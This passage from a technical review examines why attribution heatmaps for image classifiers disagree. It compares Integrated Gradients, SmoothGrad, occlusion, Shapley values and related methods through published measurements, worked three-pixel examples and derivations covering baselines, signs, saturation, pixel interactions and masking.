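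Scaling cannremove the effect of different baselines. In a linear model, changing the baseline shifts each feature's attribution by the same amount for every input. This can change the ranking of features for one input, but each feature's attributions under the two baselines still correlate perfectly across inputs. Using records of criminal defendants, Koenen and Wright found that attributions from methods other than the plain gradient ones correlated highly in this way, although their feature rankings agreed little within single predictions. Such correlations are harder to interpret for photographs than for tables, because a column has a fixed meaning, while the same pixel position may show an ear in one photograph and sky in the next.

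### Which measure for which question

None of these measures can show that a heatmap is right. As *Order in the Court* (2021) notes for text classifiers, rank correlation without an outside ground truth shows only whether two rankings are similar. Which measure is useful depends on what the person comparing the heatmaps wants to know.

To check whether two methods highlight the same part of the image, a developer should compute feature agreement or intersection over union on the top k superpixels or patches, for several values of k, and compare the results with chance. Spearman correlation and pairwise rank agreement show whether two methods rank all regions of the image similarly, which is useful only if the order of the background matters. Pearson correlation is better when strong attributions should count for more than weak ones. Sign agreement, or a correlation that keeps the signs, shows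 whether the methods agree on which regions count for or against the class. The earth mover's distance shows how far apart two highlights are, and SSIM shows whether two heatmaps are locally similar. To see where in the image two methods conflict, the developer needs a disagreement map.

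## How far do heatmaps for the same prediction differ in practice?

On real image classifiers, measured agreement between heatmaps ranges from none to almost complete. It depends on which methods researchers compare, whether those methods score pixels or regions, and how researchers set the baseline and other options.

### Near zero and 0.90 on the same network

Krishna and colleagues found that heatmaps for the same prediction ranged from almost no agreement to strong agreement, depending on which methods they compared. They explained the predictions of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, for 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a separate collection in which people have outlined the objects. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score pixels, had a Spearman correlation of 0.001 over all pixels, about what two unrelated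 heatmaps would get. Other pairs of gradient-based methods also disagreed strongly. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the outlined regions, had a correlation of 0.90 and reached between 0.82 and 0.95 on the five other measures of agreement.

Too little sampling probably doesn't explain the 0.001. Krishna and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients with 400 steps and SmoothGrad with 200 noisy copies, in both cases more than the method's inventors recommend. For LIME and KernelSHAP they used 100 masked images, after seeing no significant change beyond 50.

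The contrast between agreement about regions and disagreement about pixels fits Krishna and colleagues' suggestion that disagreement may vary with the size of the features, but the two pairs of methods also differ in how closely related they are. LIME and KernelSHAP are the same kind of regression with different weights on the masks, and they gave identical attributions on the three-pixel image. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad measure different quantities. Isolating the effect of feature size would require adding up the Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad attributions within each outlined region and comparing those totals.

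Many photographs also have only a few regions, because PASCAL VOC outlines just 20 kinds of object and treats everything else as background. With three regions there are only eight possible masks, so 100 masked images cover practically all of them and the two regressions can differ only slightly. Chance agreement is also high, since two random heatmaps would rank three regions in the same order one time in six.

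Having many features does not seem to cause strong disagreement by itself. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, disagreement did not change drastically between a dataset with 7 columns and one with 128, although LIME and KernelSHAP agreed substantially less with the other methods on the largest dataset.

The 0.001 correlation is also weak evidence that SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients pick out different pixels, because it may have been computed from signed values. Krishna and colleagues select top-k features by magnitude, but neither their main text nor their appendix states whether the correlation over pixels used signed or absolute values. The sign of a SmoothGrad attribution shows whether brightening the pixel would raise the score, while the sign of an Integrated Gradients attribution shows whether the pixel's difference from the baseline raised it. These signs are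 opposite for any pixel that is darker than the baseline and has a steady gradient. If about half the pixels were darker than the baseline, the two methods could mark the same pixels as important and still have a signed correlation near zero.

### Comparisons on other images and networks

Nieradzik and colleagues compared five methods on ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Smooth Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that averages over noisy copies of the image. They used two networks, one that identified nine kinds of wood from microscope images and one that recognised seven fertiliser treatments from drone photographs of wheat and rye. The average Pearson correlation between methods was 0.17 on 270 wood images and 0.10 on about 300 crop images. On the wood images, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM were the only pair with a correlation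 above 0.4, and only slightly. These two methods have a good deal in common by construction, since both build their heatmaps from the feature maps of the last layer.

In one of the crop photographs, agreement also depended on which class the methods were explaining. For the correct class, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient both highlighted the plants. For a wrong class (unfertilised plants), Grad-CAM highlighted the soil instead, while the gradient still highlighted the plants. A comparison that covers only the predicted class would miss this difference.

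Kanamugire and Djoumessi mapped disagreement in malaria images but published no pairwise values. Their maps show that where the methods disagree changes with the network, which an average correlation cannot show. They compared Grad-CAM with Score-CAM on three convolutional networks with nearly equal accuracy, between 96.1 and 96.3 per cent. On EfficientNet-B0, the two methods disagreed mostly near the outer boundary of the parasite and agreed in the centre. On ResNet-18, they disagreed mostly inside the parasite. On MobileNetV3, the disagreement followed fine internal structures.

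In the same study, Kanamugire and Djoumessi mildly corrupted an image with noise or blur, and the Spearman correlation between the Grad-CAM heatmaps before and after stayed above 0.9. Mild corruption thus changed one method's heatmaps much less than switching methods did in the studies of pixel heatmaps, although the measures and images differ.

The highest agreement between separately designed methods comes from *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used RISE to show where six vision transformers detected particular visual patterns, then checked the results with HSIC, which also masks parts of the image. HSIC scores a region by how strongly the network's response depends, statistically, on whether that region is visible. The researchers took the highest point of each HSIC heatmap and looked up where it ranked in the RISE heatmap, on a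 scale where 0.5 corresponds to the RISE heatmap's average value and 1 to its maximum. The median for each network was between 0.889 and 0.949.

This test is less strict than it sounds. If the average value of a heatmap lies at its 60th percentile, any pixel in the top 8 per cent scores at least 0.9, and in a 224 by 224 image that is about 4,000 pixels. The test also uses only the peak of the heatmap. Colin and colleagues had asked people to click where they expected each pattern to appear, and the median scores of those clicks were 0.06 to 0.14 lower against the HSIC heatmaps than against the RISE heatmaps. The two methods therefore differ away from their peaks. The heatmaps also explain internal patterns extracted from the networks, not class scores.

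| Methods | Network and images | What the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | ResNet-18, 1,449 photographs | All pixels, Spearman | 0.001 |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | ResNet-18, 1,449 photographs | Outlined regions, Spearman | 0.90 |
| Five methods, average over pairs | ConvNeXt, 270 wood images | All pixels, Pearson | 0.17 |
| Five methods, average over pairs | ConvNeXt, about 300 crop images | All pixels, Pearson | 0.10 |
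| RISE and HSIC | Six vision transformers | Peaks only, chance level 0.5 | 0.89 to 0.95 |

### How thin the evidence is

Few researchers have measured how much heatmaps for image classifiers disagree. Many show heatmaps side by side instead. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) write in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* that methods often produce entirely different heatmaps. They worked with three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, but they support this remark with example pictures rather than a similarity measure.

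*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) used mosaics of ImageNet photographs to measure how precisely each method highlighted the right parts. The methods did not consistently agree on which mosaics were easy to explain, which shows that they fail on different images. This is only indirect evidence of how far heatmaps differ, because two methods could both fail on a mosaic and still highlight different parts of it.

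The table covers a small part of the methods and models people use. No row includes relevance propagation, and vision transformers appear only in the test of peaks. The rows also use different measures, so they don't show whether transformers produce more or less disagreement than convolutional networks.

Generalising from one network is also risky. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) notes that earlier work measured disagreement on one model or very few. It compared many models on text and tables. For each model, it ranked pairs of methods by how much they disagreed, and these rankings often differed greatly between models. No pair disagreed strongly on every task and by every measure. If the same holds for images, the near-zero correlation on one ResNet-18 is weak evidence of how the same two methods would correlate on another network.

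Sarpong and Commey cite a more general figure, a median rank correlation below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks, and credit it to Krishna and colleagues. The journal version of Krishna and colleagues' paper contains no such median. The value 0.5 appears there only as the cut-off for a non-trivial disagreement.

### Changing only the baseline

Some of the measured disagreement may come from differences in settings. Sarpong and Commey advise matching the target score, the feature size and the baseline before calling a difference between two heatmaps a disagreement. Of these settings, the baseline has the most evidence for such an effect.

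In the three-pixel case, Integrated Gradients gives (0.571, 0.429, 0.3) with a black baseline and (0, 0, −0.3) with a white one. The path from the white baseline runs from (1, 1, 1) to (0.8, 0.6, 0.5). Along it, the sum of pixels 1 and 2 falls from 2 to 1.4, staying above the cap of 1, so their derivatives are zero and they receive no attribution. Pixel 3 falls from 1 to 0.5 with a constant derivative of 0.6, so it receives −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3. Completeness still holds, because the attributions sum to −0.3, the difference between the actual image's score of 1.3 and the white image's score of 1.6. Changing the baseline from black to white therefore turns pixel 3 from the least important pixel into the only important one, and from evidence for the class into evidence against it.

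The baseline can also determine whether methods disagree at all. The next table shows the same calculation for occlusion and exact Shapley values, and adds a mid-grey baseline in which every pixel is 0.5.

| Baseline | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (0.571, 0.429, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.2, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.4, 0.3) |
| Mid-grey | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
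| White | (0, 0, −0.3) | (0, 0, −0.3) | (0, 0, −0.3) |

With a black baseline, occlusion ranks pixels 2 and 3 differently from the other two methods. With a white baseline, all three methods agree exactly, because the sum of pixels 1 and 2 stays at or above the cap for every mixture of the image and the baseline. For this image, changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients changes the attributions more than switching from Integrated Gradients to occlusion does.

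Some published work uses white baselines. *Best of both worlds* (2021), which explains image classifiers through concepts that people can recognise, mostly reports results with a white image. The other baselines it lists are black, noise, the average image, the median image and an image chosen to make the network as uncertain as possible.

In medical images, the wrong baseline can hide what a doctor wants to see. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) studied photographs of skin lesions, in which dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a dark lesion gets almost no attribution with a black baseline. The study used uniform and Gaussian baselines instead. In the grey row of the table, pixel 3 gets zero for the same reason, because its value equals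 the baseline.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three path methods, each with three baselines, on a ResNet-18 and 500 ImageNet photographs, so the effect of the baseline can be compared with the effect of the method. Guided Integrated Gradients picks a path meant to avoid noisy gradients, and Spectral Integrated Gradients adds coarse structure before fine detail. The numbers are DiffID scores, which measure faithfulness; higher is better.

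| Method | All-zero baseline | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |
| Largest gap between methods | 0.189 | 0.060 | 0.025 |

Switching Integrated Gradients from the all-zero baseline to the blurred copy raises its score by 0.147. Keeping the all-zero baseline but changing the method raises the score by 0.098 for Guided Integrated Gradients and by 0.189 for the spectral version. The choice of baseline therefore affects the score about as much as the choice of method. With a blurred baseline, the three methods score almost the same, and plain Integrated Gradients scores higher than the guided version. These scores measure how well heatmaps match the network's behaviour, not how similar the heatmaps are, so two quite different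 heatmaps could get the same score.

The version of SHAP that Kanamugire and Djoumessi used in the malaria study averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from a set of background images. Its scattered disagreement with ordinary Integrated Gradients therefore reflects a difference in baselines rather than in method, along with any sampling noise.

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, measured where attributions build up along the path from the baseline to the photograph, averaged over 100 ImageNet photographs. Integrated Gradients collected most of its attribution early, while the blended image was still closer to the baseline than to the photograph. This may help explain why the baseline matters so much.

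Integrated Gradients is less sensitive to the baseline in at least one setting. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) applies it to a network's internal feature maps instead of to pixels, to measure how much a concept contributes to a prediction. Replacing the all-zero baseline with an average or random one largely preserved the ranking of images by concept attribution. One likely reason is that a zero in a feature map means the pattern is absent, whereas a zero pixel is just black. The ranking of pixels within one image could still change with the baseline.

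### Feature size and sign

Grouping pixels into larger features can remove a disagreement between methods. If the first two pixels of the three-pixel image form one region, blacking out that region lowers the score by 1.0, and blacking out pixel 3 lowers it by 0.3. The Integrated Gradients attributions for pixels 1 and 2 also add up to 1.0, and the region's exact Shapley value is 1.0. All three methods now give (1.0, 0.3), although occlusion ranked the single pixels differently. They agree because merging the two partly redundant pixels removes the need to divide credit between them.

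Merging features after computing a heatmap also requires choosing whether to add their signed or absolute attributions. Cohen and colleagues, for example, shrink each heatmap by a factor of 16, so that one value covers a patch of the image. If a patch contains two pixels with attributions 0.5 and −0.4, their signed total is 0.1 and the patch looks unimportant, but their absolute total is 0.9. Gradient heatmaps mix positive and negative specks, so this choice can strongly affect how the patches rank.

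Colour images raise the same problem within a single pixel, because each pixel has separate red, green and blue attributions. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three, while Murphy and Shrestha added the three signed values. A pixel with attributions 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 gets 0.3 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

Discarding the signs of attributions can turn a positive correlation between two heatmaps into a negative one, even when both come from Integrated Gradients. The Spearman correlation between the black-baseline and white-baseline heatmaps, with tied pixels sharing their average rank, falls from 0.87 to −0.87 when signs are discarded. Pixel 3 ranks last in both heatmaps when signs are kept, but last in one and first in the other when they are discarded.

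Murphy and Shrestha used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to measure the effect of attribution sign on heatmap scores. They restored each heatmap's highest-ranked pixels to a blurred image, removed them from the original, and scored the heatmap by the difference between the two results. They ranked pixels once by absolute value and once counting only positive attributions.

| Network and method | Ranked by absolute value | Ranked by positive part |
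|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SmoothGrad | 0.165 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| ViT-B/16, SmoothGrad | 0.326 | 0.053 |
| ViT-B/16, Integrated Gradients | 0.164 | 0.209 |

SmoothGrad scores about twice as high as Integrated Gradients on both networks when pixels are ranked by absolute value, but only about a quarter as high when only positive values count. The SmoothGrad heatmap is the same in both columns. This pattern is consistent with the sign having a different meaning in each method. A positive SmoothGrad value means that making the pixel brighter would raise the class score, not that the pixel as it stands supports the class. Murphy and Shrestha also observe that the methods' heatmaps look more alike when they show absolute values, so readers who see only those heatmaps may underestimate the disagreement.

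### Target score, propagation rule and number of samples

Explaining a class's probability instead of its logit can change a heatmap, because the probability also depends on the other classes' logits. Suppose the three-pixel classifier has a second class whose logit is 0.8x₃. The gradient of the first class's logit is (0, 0, 0.6), so brightening pixel 3 raises that logit. But it raises the second class's logit more, so the first class's probability falls. The gradient of that probability is about (0, 0, −0.04), so pixel 3 is still the most important pixel, but its attribution is now negative.

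Nobody seems to have measured how much the choice of output matters across a large set of photographs, and readers cannot always tell which output a heatmap explains. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published work, found that some papers left this unclear. In papers on models that combine images and text, for example, the output could have been an image-text similarity score, a training loss or something else. More often, papers did not specify which internal representation they used, and many referred only to a "feature map" or "activation" without identifying the part of the transformer. Two heatmaps labelled Grad-CAM may therefore come from different calculations.

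Relevance propagation can use different rules, so it too can produce several heatmaps for one prediction. On the second wiring of the three-pixel network, which has two hidden units, the rule without biases in the denominators gave (0.571, 0.429, 0.3). Including the bias in the denominators changes the attributions to (0, 0, 0.3) and moves pixel 3 from last place to first, because the negative relevance that pixels 1 and 2 receive through one hidden unit exactly cancels what they receive through the other.

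On vision transformers, the choice of rule can cause an error that doesn't show in the heatmap. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) examined AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers. AttnLRP has no rules for some operations in networks that merge patches from stage to stage, so a program has to use ordinary gradients there. In five such networks, the total relevance either collapsed to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times too large, and the attributions no longer added up to the target score. The heatmaps still had their highest values on the object, so a measure based only on where the highlights fall would not detect the error.

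Researchers also disagree about where relevance should end up. A vision transformer adds a code for position to each image patch, and AttnLRP gives no relevance to these codes. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) reports that heatmaps for the transformer DeiT built only from the relevance of the position codes performed as well as AttnLRP heatmaps. This makes it hard to choose between the two approaches by performance.

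Small differences in code can also change the results. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), a replication study, got different scores from earlier work for relevance propagation and for attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across layers. It traced the differences to slightly different implementations.

The number of samples is easier to deal with, because completeness provides a check for Integrated Gradients. With ten equal steps, each evaluated at its midpoint, the three-pixel image gets (0.56, 0.42, 0.3). These attributions add up to 1.28 instead of 1.3, which shows the error. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) used this check on computer-generated scenes, starting with 300 steps for each image and increasing the number, up to 30,000 if necessary, until the sum was accurate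 enough. That maximum is 100 times the largest number Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, and 75 times the 400 steps Krishna and colleagues used for every photograph. A fixed number of steps can therefore leave some heatmaps in a comparison much less accurate than others.

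## Why do the methods give different answers?

Attribution methods can still disagree when the target score, feature size and baseline are the same, because they compute different quantities. On the three-pixel image, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and exact Shapley values explained the same score with the same black baseline, but occlusion ranked pixels 2 and 3 in the opposite order from the other two methods.

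### Four quantities

Koenen and Wright argue that methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, not because some measure them badly. They illustrate their four groups with a regression problem in which the outcome is

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3^2 + x_4$$

plus random noise. Feature 1 averages 0, feature 2 averages 2, feature 3 is spread evenly between −1 and 2, and feature 4 is 1 in 40 per cent of cases and 0 otherwise. The next table applies one or two methods from each group to the exact formula, for the input (1, 2, 1, 1).

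| Quantity | Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to small changes | Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution against a fixed reference | Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution against a chosen reference, here zero | Integrated Gradients | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution against a chosen reference, here the average input | Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
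| Shapley-type average over many references | Expected Gradients, DeepSHAP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the data, and DeepSHAP does the same with DeepLIFT. Feature 2 ranks first when Integrated Gradients uses zero as its baseline and last when it uses the average input, because the feature's value, 2, is exactly the average. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients score feature 3 differently even though both compare the input with zero. Gradient times input applies the slope at the input to the whole distance from zero, which gives 2, but the squared term rises by only 1 over that distance.

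In simulations with 12 features, Koenen and Wright trained 200 networks and correlated each feature's attributions with its true effects over 1,000 test cases. Methods that use a chosen reference input and Shapley-type methods tracked the true effects well. Gradient times input tracked linear effects well but curved ones only moderately. For continuous features, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad had correlations scattered around zero.

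The gradient methods did much better than methods with a single chosen reference in a simulation with 20 features, only half of which affected the outcome. When the effects were linear, the gradient methods separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones almost perfectly. Methods with a single reference assign a contribution of zero to any feature whose value equals the reference, even if the model relies on it heavily and its slope is large.

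These distinctions apply to images because the formulas are the same. A dark skin lesion gets a low attribution against a black baseline for the same reason that feature 2 gets zero at its average value. But the size of the effects in the simulations is a poor guide to their size in images. Koenen and Wright used only dense networks, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, and their features were uncorrelated and had additive effects. In images, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and a classifier recognises an ear from many pixels in combination.

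The simulations' additive design also weakens the conclusion that different baselines cause most of the disagreement. If feature effects add up, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values must agree whenever they share a baseline, because each method assigns a feature the change in that feature's term between the baseline and the input. Such simulations can hardly reveal any other cause of disagreement among these three methods.

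Koenen and Wright found that methods with a fixed zero reference worked best on data centred on zero. This matters for photographs because many image programs subtract the dataset's mean colour before passing a photograph to the network, so an input of zero represents the mean colour instead of black. If a developer subtracts 0.5 from each value of the three-pixel image and adjusts the biases to keep the scores the same, gradient times input changes from (0, 0, 0.3) to (0, 0, 0), because pixel 3 is now zero.

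### Eight methods as linear fits

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight attribution methods as variations on one procedure. Each method creates altered versions of the input, fits a linear formula g to the model's behaviour on them, and reports the coefficients w as attributions:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\, \ell(f, g_w, x, \xi) .$$

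The random quantity ξ determines how the input changes, so its distribution defines the neighbourhood over which the fit should hold. The loss ℓ measures how badly the formula fits by comparing either scores or slopes. Han and colleagues call comparing slopes "gradient matching". The table assumes a baseline of zero.

| Method | Altered inputs | What the formula must match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise added, with its width shrinking to zero | Slopes |
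| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | Scores |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | Whole input multiplied by a random number ever closer to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Random features set to zero; inputs close to the original count more | Scores |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Scores |
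| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Drops in score |

The SmoothGrad row is short enough to derive. A linear formula has the same slope w everywhere, so the average squared mismatch between its slopes and those of the classifier is

$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi} \left\| \nabla f(x + \xi) - w \right\|^2 .$$

The best w makes the derivative of L zero:

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\nabla f(x + \xi) - w\big] = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\nabla f(x + \xi)\big] .$$

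SmoothGrad defines its attributions as the average gradient over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients uses the slope with respect to the fraction of each pixel's brightness that is present, rather than the brightness itself. By the chain rule, this slope is the pixel's value times the ordinary gradient. Averaging it over all fractions between 0 and 1 gives the formula for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline.

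C-LIME, a variant of LIME that adds noise to the image instead of hiding features, fits the classifier's scores on the noisy copies, while SmoothGrad fits its gradients. Han and colleagues show that the two methods still converge to the same attributions as the number of noisy copies grows. So for Gaussian noise, the choice of neighbourhood (how the copies are generated) matters more than the choice of loss (whether the method fits scores or gradients).

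The gradient-matching rows are true almost by definition, because the average of a set of values is always the constant with the smallest mean squared distance to them. Rewriting SmoothGrad as a fit therefore doesn't show that the fit is good. The occlusion row also needs a small adjustment, because its formula predicts the drop in score when a feature disappears, while the formulas for LIME and KernelSHAP predict the score itself. The framework still helps locate differences between methods. For example, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which were uncorrelated on photographs in Krishna and colleagues' study, use different neighbourhoods, and only Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input.

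Han and colleagues tested the framework on tables of health and credit data. For a network that predicted life expectancy from 20 features, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave similar attributions, while SmoothGrad resembled the plain gradient. The methods may have split this cleanly largely because the network was nearly linear. Its test error was only 16 per cent below that of ordinary linear regression, so the different neighbourhoods probably gave similar fits. Image classifiers are much less linear, so the five methods can differ more on them.

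### When methods must agree

For a linear model, the neighbourhood makes no difference because the slope is the same everywhere. The gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and Shapley values return each weight times the feature's distance from the baseline, which equals gradient times input when the baseline is zero. For example, pixel 3 of the three-pixel image enters the score linearly, and every method in the earlier comparison gave it 0.3 except the gradient, which gave 0.6.

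Ancona and colleagues compared the sum of the attributions for a group of features with the drop in the model's score when the whole group is removed. They proved that for gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, epsilon-rule relevance propagation and occlusion, the two are equal for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly, in which case all five methods give the same attributions. One of their networks, a shallow classifier of film reviews, was so close to linear that the methods were equivalent.

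Gradient times input gives the same attributions as basic relevance propagation on ReLU networks. Ancona and colleagues showed that relevance propagation is equivalent to a backward pass that replaces the derivative of each unit's activation function with the ratio of the unit's output to its input. For ReLU, both equal 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative. For a sigmoid unit with input 0.01, the ratio is about 50 and the derivative is 0.25. In their experiments, relevance propagation failed on networks with sigmoid units.

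This equality still holds with biases as long as the denominators include them, but biases make relevance propagation differ from DeepLIFT. With a zero baseline and no biases, every hidden ReLU unit has a reference value of zero, so DeepLIFT's ratio of changes becomes the ratio of output to input. The hidden unit in the three-pixel network has a bias of 1, so its reference value is 1 and the two methods give different scores to pixels 1 and 2.

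With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the same heatmap as gradient times input, basic relevance propagation and DeepLIFT when a ReLU network has no biases. Doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles the score of such a network, so the gradient stays constant along the line from black to the image.

Perturbation methods can still differ from these four. For the bias-free function ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and pixel values (0.8, 0.6), the four methods give (0.8, −0.6), occlusion gives (0.2, −0.6), and exact Shapley values are (0.5, −0.3). Most image classifiers used in practice contain biases or equivalent constants, so the four methods usually differ from one another too.

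SmoothGrad approaches the gradient as its noise shrinks, if the gradient exists at the image. In the three-pixel network, reducing the noise from 20 to 10 per cent lowers SmoothGrad's values for pixels 1 and 2 from about 0.08 to about 0.002, because very few noisy copies then fall below the cap. Integrated Gradients approaches gradient times input as the part of the path it averages over shrinks toward the image.

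### Saturation

Attribution methods can disagree when a classifier's score saturates, meaning that more of the same evidence no longer raises it. For example, suppose an image has a single pixel x with the value 0.8, and the target score is min(1, 2x). The score reaches its maximum at x = 0.5, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero at 0.8. SmoothGrad is close to zero unless the noise often takes the pixel below 0.5. Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the exact Shapley value all equal 1, because they compare the image with a black one.

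Saturation in one pixel causes disagreement between methods that measure how the score changes only near the image and methods that measure the change all the way to a baseline. It doesn't cause disagreement among the baseline methods. Wider noise helps SmoothGrad detect a saturated feature, but SmoothGrad still gives an average slope rather than the feature's contribution to the score.

Saturation can also affect Integrated Gradients in practice. Sarpong and Commey note that the gradient may be close to zero over long stretches of the straight path from the baseline to the image. Most of the attribution then comes from a short part of the path, and how it is divided among the pixels depends on the mixtures of image and baseline in that part. A different path between the same endpoints would give the same total but could divide it differently.

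### Interactions between pixels

Two input features, such as pixels, interact when the effect of one depends on the other. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) splits a network's output into the effect each feature has alone and the extra effects of interactions between features. It proves that 14 attribution methods can all be written as weighted sums of these effects, with weights that differ between methods.

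Their example is a classifier that recognises a study room with the score

$$f = 3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}} ,$$

where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 otherwise. When all three objects are present, the book has an effect of 3 by itself, and the combination adds 2. Shapley values split the 2 equally, so the book receives 3.67. Occlusion gives the full 2 to every object involved, because removing any of them destroys the combination. The book then receives 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, for a total of 9, although the score is only 5.

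The same calculation applies to the three-pixel image. Shown alone on a black background, pixel 1 raises the score by 0.8 and pixel 2 raises it by 0.6. Together they raise it by only 1, so their interaction is 1 − 0.8 − 0.6 = −0.4. The methods give different answers because they divide this amount differently.

| Method | Share of the −0.4 for pixel 1 | Share for pixel 2 | Attributions of pixels 1 and 2 |
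|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel shown alone | 0 | 0 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Exact Shapley values | −0.2 | −0.2 | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.229 | −0.171 | (0.571, 0.429) |
| Occlusion | −0.4 | −0.4 | (0.4, 0.2) |

Occlusion subtracts the full interaction from both pixels' scores, which moves pixel 2 below pixel 3 in the ranking. Integrated Gradients divides the interaction between the two pixels in proportion to their values, because both brighten together along the path. No further measurement of the classifier could show which split is right, because the interaction is a property of the pair.

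Deng and colleagues derive the effects from a Taylor series. A ReLU network has no Taylor series at its kinks, so they use a smooth approximation of ReLU as a guide. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) obtain the same effects by hiding features and comparing scores. This needs no derivatives, so it works for the three-pixel network.

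Ancona and colleagues give an example from a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, Integrated Gradients gave high attributions to the empty space in the middle, and occlusion did not. They then removed pixels one by one in the order each heatmap ranked them. At first, removing the pixels ranked highest by occlusion changed the network's score faster. From about 20 pixels onwards, following the Integrated Gradients ranking changed it more. Their explanation is that each empty pixel matters little alone, because its neighbours also show the gap, but removing many of them lowers the score. Both heatmaps therefore reflected how the network behaved, although one digit cannot establish how common this is.

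### What "absent" means

Any method that compares an image with a version missing some features must replace those features with something. The simplest choice is a fixed colour. Another approach averages the classifier's score over many replacements drawn from the data, either ignoring the visible pixels (marginal sampling) or choosing replacements consistent with them (conditional sampling).

The difference matters when pixels are correlated. Suppose a classifier's score is the value of pixel 1, and pixel 2, which the classifier ignores, always has the same value as pixel 1. Both pixels are 0.8 in the image and average 0.5 across the dataset.

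| Method | Marginal sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (0.3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Exact Shapley values | (0.3, 0) | (0.15, 0.15) |

Marginal sampling replaces pixel 1 with an average value of 0.5, so the score falls by 0.3 and pixel 1 gets all the credit. Conditional sampling can recover pixel 1's value from pixel 2, so hiding either pixel alone doesn't change the score, and occlusion gives both pixels zero credit. Conditional Shapley values give half of the credit to pixel 2, which the classifier never uses.

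Marginal sampling gives credit only to pixels that the model uses in its calculation, but as Fumagalli and colleagues point out, it breaks the dependence between features and so evaluates the model on combinations that are rare or absent in the data. Conditional sampling keeps the combinations plausible, but it mixes the model's use of a feature with the information that one feature carries about another. Sarpong and Commey describe researchers on both sides of this argument, and they present debugging as a natural use for marginal values and measuring predictive importance as a natural use for conditional ones.

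For photographs, conditional sampling requires a second model to fill in missing regions. Sarpong and Commey mention methods that sample the hidden patch from an estimated distribution given its surroundings, or fill it in with an image generator. If a method hides a dog's left eye and the generator redraws it from the rest of the face, the classifier's score may barely fall. A grey square over the same eye removes the evidence and adds an unusual shape. So two occlusion heatmaps can differ even when the classifier and the patch are the same.

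### Masking and interaction in GRANITE

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement to how a method hides features (masking) and how much of each interaction it gives to a feature. The paper distinguishes three ways of handling interactions. A pure effect is the change in output when a feature appears alone, a partial effect is the Shapley value, and a full effect is the change in output when the feature is removed from the complete input, as in occlusion.

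They proved that if methods A and B use the same masking, their attributions for feature i differ only through interactions that involve i:

$$\phi_A(i) - \phi_B(i) = \sum_{S \ni i,\; |S| \ge 2} w_S\, \Delta(S) .$$

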